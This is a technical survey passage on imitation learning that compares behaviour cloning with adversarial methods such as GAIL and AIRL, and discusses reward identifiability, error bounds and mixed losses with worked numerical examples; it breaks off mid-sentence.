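# Combining supervised and adversarial objectives when learning rewards from expert behaviour

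## Supervised and adversarial ways to learn from demonstrations

In imitation learning, a program learns a task from records of an expert doing it, and nobody scores the program's own attempts. The expert may be a person, such as a human driver, or another program. Supervised methods treat every recorded decision as a labelled example and train the learner to make the same decision. Adversarial methods train a classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's, then train the learner to increase the score the classifier gives it. Supervised training is quick but often stops improving before the learner reaches the expert's level. Adversarial training tends to produce better performance but requires far more practice in the environment, so several research groups have combined the two in the hope of getting the benefits of both.

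### States, actions, policies and rewards

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning (RL), which is learning by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. At each step the learner is in a *state* $s$, which describes the situation, such as the joint angles and speeds of a walking robot. It takes an *action* $a$, such as a set of motor torques, then the environment moves to a next state $s'$ and the learner receives a numerical *reward* $r$. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives a probability to each action in each state. RL keeps the reward fixed and searches for the policy that collects the most reward over time, with each later step discounted by a factor $\gamma$ a little below 1. *Demonstrations* are recorded states and the actions the expert took in them, without rewards.

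Language models fit the same scheme. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or a piece of one) as the action; the environment only appends the token. The reward is missing because a conversation, unlike a game of Go, has no outcome that marks a reply as good.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) runs RL backwards: it starts from the expert's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it.

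### Why learn a reward at all

Ho and Ermon (2016) argue in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that learning a reward is an indirect way to get a learner to act like the expert. It also takes a lot of computation, since many IRL algorithms solve a full RL problem in their inner loop. A learned reward therefore needs to be useful for something besides imitation.

One use of a learned reward is to train new policies when the environment changes. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained on demonstrations from a simulated four-legged "ant" running forwards, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A policy that had imitated the intact ant almost perfectly scored −58.8 on the damaged one and did not move it forward. With a new policy, trained from scratch on the reward learned from the intact ant, the damaged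 ant turned to face the right way and crawled on its hind legs, scoring 130.3. Training on the true reward gave 315.5, so the learned reward kept a useful part of the task but lost a good deal of it.

Sun and van der Schaar point out that a reward model can also score and rank several candidate answers from a language model at inference time, so a developer can discard the weak ones without retraining.

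Sometimes researchers only want to learn the reward. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, gives the example of a health economist who observes physicians' treatment decisions and wants to know how the physicians weigh risk against benefit. A program that reproduced the decisions would not answer that question.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Behaviour does not uniquely determine the reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the example of a reward that is the same constant for every action in every state, which makes every behaviour optimal, including the demonstrated one. Multiplying a reward by a positive number also does not change which behaviour is optimal.

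A subtler case matters more in practice. Suppose a robot earns 1 for reaching a goal. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential (minus the distance to the goal will do), and replace the reward by

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

This change is called *potential-based shaping*. With $\gamma$ close to 1, it gives the robot a small extra reward for approaching the goal and a small penalty for retreating. Over a whole run, the discounted extra terms cancel in pairs, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the run began. Every policy therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

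Modern IRL usually assumes an expert who chooses with some randomness and favours actions of higher value. Kang sets out a result from econometrics showing that, when the amount of randomness is fixed, two rewards produce the same behaviour in such an expert if and only if they differ by a shaping term, averaged over next states. More data does not help distinguish such rewards. Fixing the randomness rules out rescaling, because doubling the reward would make the expert's choices more decisive. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of IRL in transport research, cautions that adding a constant to the reward is harmless only when episode length is fixed or otherwise controlled. If an episode can end early, a bonus on every step gives the agent a reason to prolong it.

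Whether this ambiguity does harm depends on how the reward will be used. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, compared the ambiguity each kind of data leaves with the ambiguity each application can tolerate. The ambiguity left by expert demonstrations is mostly harmless when computing an optimal policy for the same environment, but it can matter in a new one. When rewards may depend on the next state, behaviour constrains only the average reward over the next states that can occur, and leaves the reward for impossible transitions free. If the dynamics change, some of those transitions become possible. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the dynamics differ, a reward that fitted the old environment perfectly can take essentially any value in the new one.

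Fu and colleagues saw a milder version of this in a small maze. They learned rewards while the path to the goal ran round one side of a wall, then moved the opening to the other side. Rewards that could depend on the action still favoured the old route, which was now blocked.

### Behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning (BC) ignores rewards altogether. It raises the probability that the policy gives to each action the expert took:

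$$L_{\text{BC}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{expert}}\big[\log \pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each state, which is ordinary classification when the actions are discrete. It needs only the recorded state-action pairs, not access to the environment. Sun and van der Schaar note that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of a language model on reference answers uses the same loss, with tokens as the actions. The known weakness of behavioural cloning is that small mistakes compound, because they lead the policy into states that the demonstrations never covered.

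### The adversarial game

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced, adds a discriminator $D(s,a)$, a classifier whose output lies between 0 and 1. With $D$ high for the expert, the game is

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1-D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi).$$

$H$ is the entropy of the policy, a measure of its randomness, and $\lambda$ sets how much the randomness counts. (Ho and Ermon set $\lambda$ to zero on all their tasks but one. They also label the classes the other way round, so that $D$ is high for the learner and $\log D$ is a cost.) The two expectations run over different data: the expert's recorded pairs, and the pairs that the policy produces when it acts for itself. Training alternates between the players:

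1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the states and actions.
2. Update the discriminator to give high values to the expert's pairs and low values to the policy's.
3. Turn the discriminator's output into a reward for each step the policy took. Jena, Liu and Sycara (2020), in *Augmenting GAIL with BC for sample efficient imitation learning*, use $-\log(1-D)$.
4. Improve the policy on that reward with an RL algorithm, usually one that limits how far the policy can move in a single update.
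5. Go back to step 1, since the policy has changed and the old discriminator is out of date.

For a fixed policy, the best possible discriminator is $D^* = p_E/(p_E+p_\pi)$, where $p_E$ is how often a state-action pair occurs in the expert's behaviour and $p_\pi$ is how often it occurs in the policy's. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), the image-generation paper from which GAIL borrows the game, proves that the game has a single solution, where the two distributions are equal and $D^*$ is ½ everywhere.

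Neither method is better on every task. On a simulated humanoid, Ho and Ermon found that GAIL matched the expert at every dataset size they tried, while BC never passed 60% of the expert's performance. On Reacher, a simple arm-reaching task, BC needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. GAIL also needed about as many environment steps as it had taken to train the expert by RL.

### A discriminator with a reward inside it

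At the end of a successful GAIL run the discriminator outputs ½ for everything, which makes it useless as a reward for training anyone else. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), from Fu and colleagues, gets round this by fixing the form of the discriminator:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a\mid s)}.$$

Only $f$ is learned here. The term $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the current policy's own probability for the action, which the program looks up and fills in. The training loop is GAIL's, with a different reward in step 3:

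$$\log D - \log(1-D) = f(s,a) - \log\pi(a\mid s).$$

The policy therefore maximises $f$ plus a bonus for staying random. When the policy matches the expert, $D$ is ½ everywhere, as before, but $\exp f$ must now equal the expert's probability $\pi_E(a\mid s)$, so $f$ retains information about the expert.

According to Kang, at a perfect solution $f = \log\pi_E$, the logarithm of the expert's choice probabilities, and supervised estimation of those probabilities yields the same thing. This value shows how attractive an action is relative to the others in that state, but not whether the attraction comes from immediate or later reward. To separate the two, Fu and colleagues build shaping into the network, writing $f = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$ and keeping $g$ as the reward. By Kang's account, $g$ is guaranteed to recover the true reward, up to a constant, only if that reward depends on the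 state alone, the dynamics are deterministic, the states are sufficiently connected, and training reaches the exact solution.

Fu and colleagues' experiments, though limited, agree with the theory. In small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, the state-only version recovered the true reward. The version that also took actions as input learned a shaped reward, and when they changed the dynamics, a policy trained on that reward did only marginally better than random. But the state-only restriction can hurt performance in plain imitation. On the simulated Half-Cheetah, it cut AIRL's score from 1839.8 to 891.9.

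### One state, two actions

Suppose a single state has two actions, A and B. The expert chooses A 80% of the time and B 20%. The policy currently chooses each 50% of the time.

The ideal $f$ is $\log 0.8$ for A and $\log 0.2$ for B. For action A the discriminator gives $D = 0.8/(0.8+0.5) = 0.615$, and the policy's reward is $\log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47$. For B, $D = 0.2/(0.2+0.5) = 0.286$ and the reward is $\log(0.2/0.5) = -0.92$. The RL step therefore shifts probability from B to A, and the rewards shift in response:

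| Policy's probability of A | D for A | Reward for A | D for B | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.615 | 0.47 | 0.286 | −0.92 |
| 70% | 0.533 | 0.13 | 0.400 | −0.41 |
| 80% | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.471 | −0.12 | 0.667 | 0.69 |

At 80%, both rewards are zero and nothing pushes the policy either way. If it overshoots to 90%, B has the higher reward, which pushes the policy back. GAIL's reward $-\log(1-D)$ settles at the same point, but both actions receive 0.69 there. By the caution about episode length, this constant amounts to a small reward for prolonging the episode.

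The policy's training signal vanishes, but $f$, the part a researcher would freeze and reuse, stays at −0.22 for A and −1.61 for B. A new policy trained on $f$ with the same randomness bonus again chooses A 80% of the time and B 20%. Without the bonus it would choose A every time, so even a perfectly learned $f$ reproduces the expert's behaviour only under the right training procedure.

BC also reaches 80/20, and more directly. Its loss falls from 0.69 at an even split to its minimum of 0.50 at 80/20. With one state, then, the adversarial game adds nothing. It can help only when actions affect which states come next, because $p_E$ and $p_\pi$ then also reflect how often the expert and the policy visit each state, and the discriminator penalises the policy for straying from the expert's states. Mixing the two losses doesn't introduce a new optimum, since the expert's policy minimises both.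 If mixing helps, it must be because data is scarce, training is limited or networks are imperfect, as is normal in practice.

### Where supervision can enter

The most direct place is the policy's loss. Jena and colleagues write it as

$$L = \alpha\,L_{\text{BC}} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{adv}},$$

where $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the RL loss on the discriminator's reward. The mixing weight $\alpha$ runs from 0, purely adversarial, to 1, purely supervised. This is policy supervision, and the learned reward feels it only indirectly, through the different behaviour that the discriminator then has to classify.

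Reward supervision acts on $f$ instead. If we know the true reward for some recorded steps, or have labels for which answers are correct, a squared error or similar term can pull $f$ towards those values while the discriminator trains. *Hybrid-AIRL* (Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues, 2026) does this with a second weight.

Supervised learning can also just initialise the policy for adversarial training. Ho and Ermon suggested starting GAIL from a cloned policy to save environment steps. The two losses are never optimised together, so nothing prevents the adversarial stage from undoing what the policy learned from cloning.

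The last option keeps the cloned policy as a frozen reference during RL and penalizes the learner for giving actions very different probabilities from the reference's. Sun and van der Schaar describe this as standard when developers train language models on learned rewards, and the reference is commonly the SFT model. The penalty resembles the mixed loss, but a BC term acts on the expert's recorded states, whereas the penalty applies in whatever states the learner reaches, including those where the cloned policy is unreliable.

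To find out whether a hybrid beats its parts, a researcher has to compare it with both pure methods on the same demonstrations. If a hybrid beats AIRL, the gain may come entirely from its cloning term, and BC alone might have done as well. In their main experiments, Silue and colleagues compared their hybrid with only one other imitation method, AIRL. Jena and colleagues included both pure methods, but they trained BC on 70% of the data and held back the rest for validation, while GAIL and their hybrid trained on all of it. Hybrids supervised with true rewards also need to be compared with a baseline that fits the reward to those labels with no adversarial term, because neither BC nor AIRL receives that information.

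## What theory says about each objective and their mixture

A cloned policy that picks the wrong action 1% of the time on a 100-step task would lose an average of one step per run if each mistake affected only that step. If instead the first mistake takes the policy to states absent from the demonstrations, and it does not recover before the run ends, the average run spends about 37 steps off course. Only 37% of runs ($0.99^{100} = 0.366$) would finish without a mistake.

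This is *compounding error*, and the loss grows faster than the length of the task. With an error rate of 0.1%, the same policy loses 4.9 steps in a run of 100 and 18.8 in a run of 200, nearly four times as many.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classical bound. If a policy errs at a rate $\epsilon$ in the states the expert visits, and each of $T$ steps has a cost of at most 1, the policy's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most $T^2\epsilon$. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, the bound is 100, which is already the maximum possible cost of the run, so it guarantees nothing. The bound is tight in the sense that the excess cost does grow quadratically with $T$ on some tasks.

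The same paper has a better bound, $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one mistake can add to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards. On a task where the expert recovers within a few steps, $u$ is small and the bound grows linearly with $T$. But $\epsilon$ must now be the error rate in the states the *learner* visits. DAgger, the algorithm that Ross and colleagues propose, collects those states by running the learner, asks the expert what it would have done in each one, and retrains on all the data collected so far. This requires an expert to be available during training. Adversarial methods also train in the learner's own states, but the only expert data they need is the original recordings.

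### A kinder bound for cloning

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that, with the loss most people use, cloning needs fewer demonstrations than the quadratic bound seemed to imply. The bound was usually read to mean that the number of demonstrations must grow with $T^2$.

The older argument has two steps. With $n$ demonstrations and a set $\Pi$ of candidate policies, the error rate per step is roughly $\log|\Pi|/n$; the argument then multiplies this rate by the horizon and by the largest possible return. Neither step can be improved by itself. Foster and colleagues avoid both by counting errors per run instead of per step. The log loss, summed over a demonstration, is the negative log-probability that the policy gives to the expert's whole sequence of choices. Minimising it is therefore maximum likelihood estimation over entire runs, and standard statistics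 says that the learner's distribution over runs approaches the expert's at a rate of $1/n$, however long the runs are. For a deterministic expert, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $J$ is the expected return and $R$ is the largest return a run can earn. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, the learner loses at most 14% of $R$. The horizon doesn't appear anywhere.

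Errors still compound, but the compounding is already counted in the chance that a run contains at least one disagreement between learner and expert. This chance is the same whichever of them is acting, because the two are in the same situation until they first disagree. A run without a disagreement loses no reward, and a run with one loses at most $R$. In the opening example 63% of runs contain a disagreement, so the loss can be large. But the log loss controls that 63% directly, whereas the older argument controls only the 1% chance of disagreement at each step and gives a looser bound when it converts this to whole runs.

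The result requires that the set of policies contain the expert and that the policy use the same parameters at every step, as neural networks normally do. Otherwise $\log|\Pi|$ itself grows with the horizon. If every step can earn a reward of 1, then $R = T$ and the growth is linear in $T$. With a stochastic expert, the error falls only as $1/\sqrt{n}$ in the worst case, and with rewards at every step the number of demonstrations may again have to grow with $T^2$. Foster and colleagues prove that methods which query the expert during training can't beat these rates for every set of policies, though such methods do help in particular cases.

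In their experiments, the performance gap between cloned policies and the expert did not grow with the length of the run on a simulated two-legged walker or the Atari game Beamrider. The gap did grow with length on a third task, closing brackets in the right order, possibly because longer bracket sequences also needed a more complex expert network.

### Where the kinder bound stops

The condition that the policy class contains the expert is strong. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied what happens without it, which is the normal case for a small language model trained on text from a larger one. They constructed classes in which the best available policy is within a squared distance $\epsilon^2$ of the expert, yet training with the log loss selects one whose squared distance grows like $\epsilon^2 T$. Every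 objective that adds up a loss per token has this problem in the worst case. A min–max estimator avoids it in principle but is impractical to compute, and under a standard cryptographic assumption no efficient algorithm can do much better than linear growth in general. Errors can therefore compound again when the policy class is limited, which gives some support for adding an objective that compares whole behaviours, although the min–max estimator differs from GAIL.

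Continuous actions cause a different failure. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that a smooth, deterministic imitator's error can grow exponentially with the horizon, even when the expert is equally smooth and the system naturally damps small disturbances. The log-loss analysis does not help because it requires the learner's action distribution to be close to the expert's in a very strict sense. A learner choosing among a few actions can match the expert exactly most of the time, but one that outputs a continuous value, such as a motor torque, is always slightly off.

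Their construction uses two systems, each with its own expert, that a learner can't distinguish using the demonstrations. Each expert keeps its own system stable and would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would keep both stable but would be poor imitation. A learner that imitates well must therefore destabilise one of the systems, and there its small errors grow exponentially. Foster and colleagues' walker also had continuous actions but showed no such growth, so errors don't grow this way in every continuous task. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough. They also find that more complex policies help, such as ones that commit to several actions at a time. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) examines this remedy and changes to how the demonstrations are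 gathered.

The exponential lower bound applies to every algorithm that learns from recordings alone, including inverse reinforcement learning without access to the environment. A hybrid loss whose adversarial term is computed offline would therefore still be subject to it. If adversarial training helps on such tasks, it is because the learner interacts with the environment.

### What practice buys

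*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) treats imitation as a game between a learner and a discriminator, and bounds how far the learner's performance can fall below the expert's when the game is solved to within $\epsilon$. If the discriminator scores states and actions from the learner's own runs, the worst-case gap is proportional to $\epsilon T$, where $T$ is the number of steps in a run. If it can only compare actions in the expert's states, the worst-case gap is proportional to $\epsilon T^2$. However, the same $\epsilon$ is not equally easy to reach in both games, and Swamy and colleagues describe the first as harder to solve but with the stronger guarantee.

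One of their examples is a cliff, where a single wrong action leaves the learner at the bottom until the end. Suppose the learner steps off at the very start in 1% of its 100-step runs and is otherwise perfect. Its error rate averaged over the expert's states is 0.01%, because it can go wrong only on the first of the 100 steps. But in its own runs, it spends about 1% of all steps at the bottom, so the cloning loss understates the damage a hundredfold. The expert is never at the bottom, so the discriminator can penalise every step there, and the adversarial loss reflects the full damage.

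Practice can also fill gaps in the demonstrations. For example, a two-step task might start at X or Y with equal probability. From either place, the expert's action leads to a good state and the other action leads to a bad one. By chance, every demonstration starts at X. Cloning learns nothing about Y, and if it chooses each action there half the time, a quarter of all runs end badly. The adversarial learner has no demonstrations from Y either, but the discriminator rewards reaching the good state because every demonstration ends there, so the learner finds the right action at Y by trial and error. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) analyses this kind of recovery in states that the demonstrations never visit.

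### What practice costs

*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares how many demonstrations and practice episodes different methods need to reduce the error to $\epsilon$. In the first five rows below, the error is the *imitation gap*, the expert's expected return minus the learner's.

| Method | Expert | Error | Demonstrations | Practice episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
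| Log-loss cloning | Deterministic | Imitation gap | $1/\epsilon$ | 0 |
| Log-loss cloning | Any | Imitation gap | $1/\epsilon^2$ | 0 |
| MB-TAIL (adversarial, small state spaces) | Deterministic | Imitation gap | $1/\epsilon$ | $1/\epsilon^2$ |
| OPT-AIL (adversarial) | Any | Imitation gap | $1/\epsilon^2$ | $1/\epsilon^2$ |
| MB-AIL (adversarial) | Any | Imitation gap | $1/\epsilon^2$ | $1/\epsilon^2$ |
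| Dually Regularized AIL | Any | Regularised gap | $1/\epsilon$ | $1/\epsilon$ |

When the data required grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, a tenfold smaller error takes a hundred times as much data. On ordinary imitation error, the number of demonstrations needed grows at least as fast for all of these adversarial methods as for cloning, and they all need practice as well. The table favours cloning, but it omits every factor that depends on the horizon or the complexity of the task, and its cloning rows assume that the policy class contains the expert. The adversarial methods can help with long horizons, complex tasks and policy classes that don't contain the expert.

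The bounds in the table are also worst cases. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) introduces MB-AIL, which learns a model of the environment and needs less data when returns vary less. A nearly deterministic task therefore needs much less data than the table's bounds. According to Zhou and colleagues, the lower bound that Li and colleagues prove for practice contains a term $\epsilon^{-2}e^{-N}$, where $N$ is the number of demonstrations. Ignoring constants, for an error of 0.01 this term is 10,000 with no demonstrations and below 1 with ten. Demonstrations can therefore replace some practice, at least in this term of the bound.

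Running an episode on a robot requires physical movement and may break something, whereas a language model's environment only appends tokens, so an episode takes only computing time.

### Penalising the reward and the policy together

The last row of the table is the method that Zhou and colleagues propose. It is close to a hybrid because it can use a cloned policy as its frozen reference. They start from the adversarial game and add two penalties:

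$$\max_r\min_\pi\; J_r^\tau(\pi_E) - J_r^\tau(\pi) - \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{t}\Big[\omega\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[r_t^2] + (1-\omega)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_t^2]\Big].$$

The squared terms keep the learned reward small on both the expert's and the learner's data, with $\beta$ setting their strength and $\omega$ the split between the two. The other penalty is inside $J_r^\tau$, which is the return under reward $r$ minus $\tau$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, summed over the steps. The KL divergence, $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum p\log(p/q)$, is zero only when the two distributions are equal. If the reference is uniform instead of cloned, the penalty amounts to the usual bonus for randomness.

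Each round of training goes as follows:

1. Using all earlier episodes, estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward after action $a$ in state $s$ under the current $r$, with a bonus for actions that the learner has rarely tried.
2. Set the policy to $\pi(a\mid s)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\exp(Q(s,a)/\tau)$.
3. Run it for one episode.
4. Raise the reward on the demonstrated actions and lower it on the learner's, while the penalty limits the size of the reward.

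After $K$ rounds, the method returns one of the $K$ policies at random. If the reference is a cloned policy, step 2 starts from its action probabilities and shifts probability towards actions with high estimated value. A large $\tau$ keeps the result close to the cloned policy.

Zhou and colleagues prove that the method's error falls as $1/K + 1/N$, even for stochastic experts, for whom cloning's worst-case error falls only as $1/\sqrt{N}$. But the error in their theorem is the distance from the solution of the *penalised* game, which may differ from the expert's policy when the penalties are fixed, so the result does not show that the method beats cloning.

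The one-state example from earlier, where the expert picks A 80% of the time, shows the difference. With a uniform reference, $\tau = \beta = 1$, $\omega = ½$ and unlimited data, the solution of the penalised game picks A about 66% of the time, because moving a little from 80% towards the reference reduces the policy penalty by more than it increases the loss in the game. Lowering $\tau$ to 0.1 brings the solution to about 78%. If the reference already picks A 80% of the time, the solution is exactly 80%. Using a cloned policy as the reference therefore removes the bias if the clone is accurate, but otherwise biases the solution towards the clone's errors. Zhou and colleagues say that their rates do not carry over to the ordinary imitation gap. Extending them to that gap would require shrinking the penalties as the data grows, which makes the bounds worse.

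### Two directions of divergence

So far the comparison has been about which states each loss covers. The losses also penalise different kinds of mistake. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, write the common imitation objectives as divergences between the expert and the learner:

- Cloning minimises the *forward* divergence $\text{KL}(\pi_E\,\|\,\pi)$ between action choices, averaged over the expert's states.
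- AIRL minimises the *reverse* divergence $\text{KL}(\rho_\pi\,\|\,\rho_E)$, where $\rho$ is how often each state-action pair occurs.
- GAIL minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the two, apart from its entropy term.

The forward divergence averages over what the expert does. It becomes very large if the learner gives almost no probability to something the expert often does, so the learner tends to spread out and cover everything the expert does ("mode-covering"). The reverse divergence averages over what the learner does. It becomes large if the learner often does something the expert almost never does, but stays fairly small if the learner picks one of the expert's habits and drops the rest ("mode-seeking"). *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) describes mode-seeking results as safer but less varied.

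AIRL therefore differs from cloning in the direction of its divergence and in matching states as well as actions. To separate these two effects, Ghasemipour and colleagues built FAIRL, a version of AIRL that minimises the forward divergence over states and actions. With four demonstrations on the simulated Half-Cheetah, cloning scored −62, AIRL 8043 and FAIRL 7924. On the Ant, the scores were 82, 6024 and 6607 respectively. Ghasemipour and colleagues attribute the gain over cloning to matching states, since FAIRL did about as well as AIRL or better.

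That conclusion seems right for these tasks, but it has limits. Ghasemipour and colleagues kept only every twentieth step of each demonstration, which is standard in this literature but puts cloning at a disadvantage. The cloning scores were also erratic, falling on the Walker task from 1804 with four demonstrations to 726 with 32. More importantly for hybrids, a trained running gait gives a learner few distinct behaviours to choose between. Ghasemipour and colleagues say that their tests neither support nor reject the idea that mode-seeking helps, and that settling it would need experts who solve a task in several ways.

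### When the weight can matter

In the one-state example, mixing the two losses introduced no new optimum. The divergences show that this holds more generally, as long as data is unlimited, the discriminator is perfect and the policy is flexible enough to reproduce the expert. The cloning loss is the forward divergence plus the expert's own randomness, which no learner can change, and both divergences are zero when the learner acts like the expert. The mixing weight can then change how fast training gets there, and nothing else. (An entropy bonus that stays on would shift the adversarial optimum slightly, as in the penalised game.)

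A weight can affect the final policy only if one of the three assumptions fails, and mixing can't repair every such failure. Suppose that in ten demonstrations of the one-state task the expert chooses A seven times, although its true rate is 80%. Cloning learns a rate of 70%, and so does adversarial training with a perfect discriminator on the same demonstrations. Averaging the two losses also gives 70%, because both contain the same sampling error. When data is scarce, a hybrid can help if the scarcity affects the two terms differently, as it did at Y, where cloning provided no information but the adversarial term still provided some.

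Combining the objectives is more likely to help when the discriminator is imperfect. The discriminator's errors shift the adversarial optimum away from the expert, and the cloning term pulls the policy back toward the expert in the states that the demonstrations cover.

The third failure, a policy that can't represent the expert's behaviour, is the easiest to work out exactly. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) describes a racing driver who steers around an obstacle, sometimes left and sometimes right. A learner limited to a single bell curve of steering angles averages the two and drives into the obstacle.

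Here is a version with numbers. The expert goes left, into the obstacle or right with probabilities (0.4995, 0.001, 0.4995). The learner can only be one of two policies:

| | A: (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) | B: (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a collision | 20% | 5% |
| Cloning loss | 0.917 | 1.552 |
| Reverse divergence | 0.882 | 0.610 |
| Mixture, supervised weight 0.2 | 0.889 | 0.799 |
| Mixture, supervised weight 0.5 | 0.899 | 1.081 |

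Cloning gives policy A a lower loss than policy B, even though A hits the obstacle four times as often. Policy B goes right only 5% of the time, whereas the expert does so in half of the demonstrations, and this alone adds 1.50 to B's loss. A's collisions add little to its loss because the loss averages over what the expert does, and the expert almost never collides. Under the reverse divergence, the same collisions add $0.2\log(0.2/0.001) = 1.06$ to A's total.

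The mixture ranks B higher when the supervised weight is below about 0.30 and A higher when it is above. The change is abrupt because there are only two policies, and with a continuous range it would usually be gradual. B is better for avoiding the obstacle, while A is better for predicting which way the driver will go.

The result also depends on the adversarial method. Ke and colleagues classify GAIL's Jensen–Shannon divergence as mode-covering, while Ghasemipour and colleagues describe it as more mode-seeking than cloning. In this example the divergence is 0.072 for A and 0.151 for B, so a perfect version of GAIL would choose A, as cloning does, and no mixing weight would select B. That fits Ke and colleagues' experiments, in which learners trained on the Jensen–Shannon divergence steered between the expert's options and those trained on the reverse divergence settled on one. This argument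 for mixing therefore applies to methods like AIRL but not to GAIL, though a hybrid of cloning and GAIL may still help for other reasons.

The threshold of 0.30 also doesn't transfer to other tasks. If the expert collided once in a million runs instead of once in a thousand, the cloning losses would hardly change, but the reverse divergence would rise to 2.263 for A and 0.955 for B, and the threshold would rise to about 0.67. The threshold therefore depends largely on the frequency of very rare events, which is hard to estimate from a dataset. Even at the original rate, 1,000 demonstrations have a 37% chance of containing no collisions. A researcher can't calculate the right weight from the demonstrations, so they have to find it by trial or anneal it, lowering the supervised share as training goes on.

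## Adding a cloning loss to adversarial imitation in simulated control

Jena and colleagues presented the first full test of a summed loss at the 2020 Conference on Robot Learning. Their version of GAIL is now dated because it learns only from data collected by the current policy. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents for *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* and found that algorithms that reuse older data need far fewer environment steps. But Jena and colleagues compared cloning, GAIL, the two in sequence and the two added together on the same tasks, so their results are still useful for seeing what each part contributes.

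### Cloning as an extra advantage

GAIL's policy update weights each action by its *advantage*, an estimate of how much better the action was than the policy's usual choice in that state:

$$L_{\text{adv}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[A(s,a)\log\pi(a\mid s)\big],\qquad A(s,a) = -\log(1-D(s,a)) + \gamma V(s') - V(s).$$

The *value function* $V$, or critic, separately predicts how much discriminator reward is still to come from a state. An action that turns out better than predicted has a positive advantage, and the update makes it more likely.

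The cloning loss averages over the expert's data and this loss averages over the learner's. To write them in the same form, Jena and colleagues multiply and divide the cloning loss by $\rho_\pi(s,a)$, the frequency of each state-action pair in the learner's behaviour:

$$L_{\text{BC}} = -\sum_{s,a}\rho_E\log\pi = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a)}\log\pi(a\mid s)\Big].$$

The mixed loss is then a single policy update with a combined advantage:

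$$\alpha L_{\text{BC}} + (1-\alpha)L_{\text{adv}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\Big(\alpha\frac{\rho_E}{\rho_\pi} + (1-\alpha)A\Big)\log\pi(a\mid s)\Big].$$

In the earlier one-state example, the expert picks A 80% of the time and the learner picks it 50% of the time, so the ratio $\rho_E/\rho_\pi$ is 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Only the difference between actions affects the expected update, so cloning pushes A up by 0.6 and B down by 0.6 relative to the average. With a perfect discriminator, GAIL's reward $-\log(1-D)$ equals $\log(1+\rho_E/\rho_\pi)$, which is 0.96 for A and 0.34 for B, or 0.31 either side of the average. Both terms depend on the same ratio, but cloning responds about twice as strongly here. GAIL adds a value function, which credits an action for the states it leads to. Cloning has the advantage of needing no discriminator, so its signal is useful from the first update.

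However, this rewriting is valid only if the learner sometimes visits every state-action pair that the expert visits. Where $\rho_\pi$ is zero, the ratio is undefined and an average over the learner's data omits the pair, while the original cloning loss includes it. Early in training, a learner that falls over immediately never reaches most of the expert's states, which are the states where it could learn the most from cloning.

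Jena and colleagues then replace $\rho_E$ with 1 for pairs in the dataset and 0 for all others. That might work in a small grid, but a robot with continuous joint angles will practically never reproduce a recorded pair exactly, so its bonus would almost always be zero. Computing the cloning loss directly on the recorded pairs avoids both problems. The combined advantage is useful for interpreting the mixed loss but is a poor way to compute it.

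### Letting the weight decay

Jena and colleagues start with almost pure cloning and reduce its share exponentially. At iteration $t$ the mixing weight is

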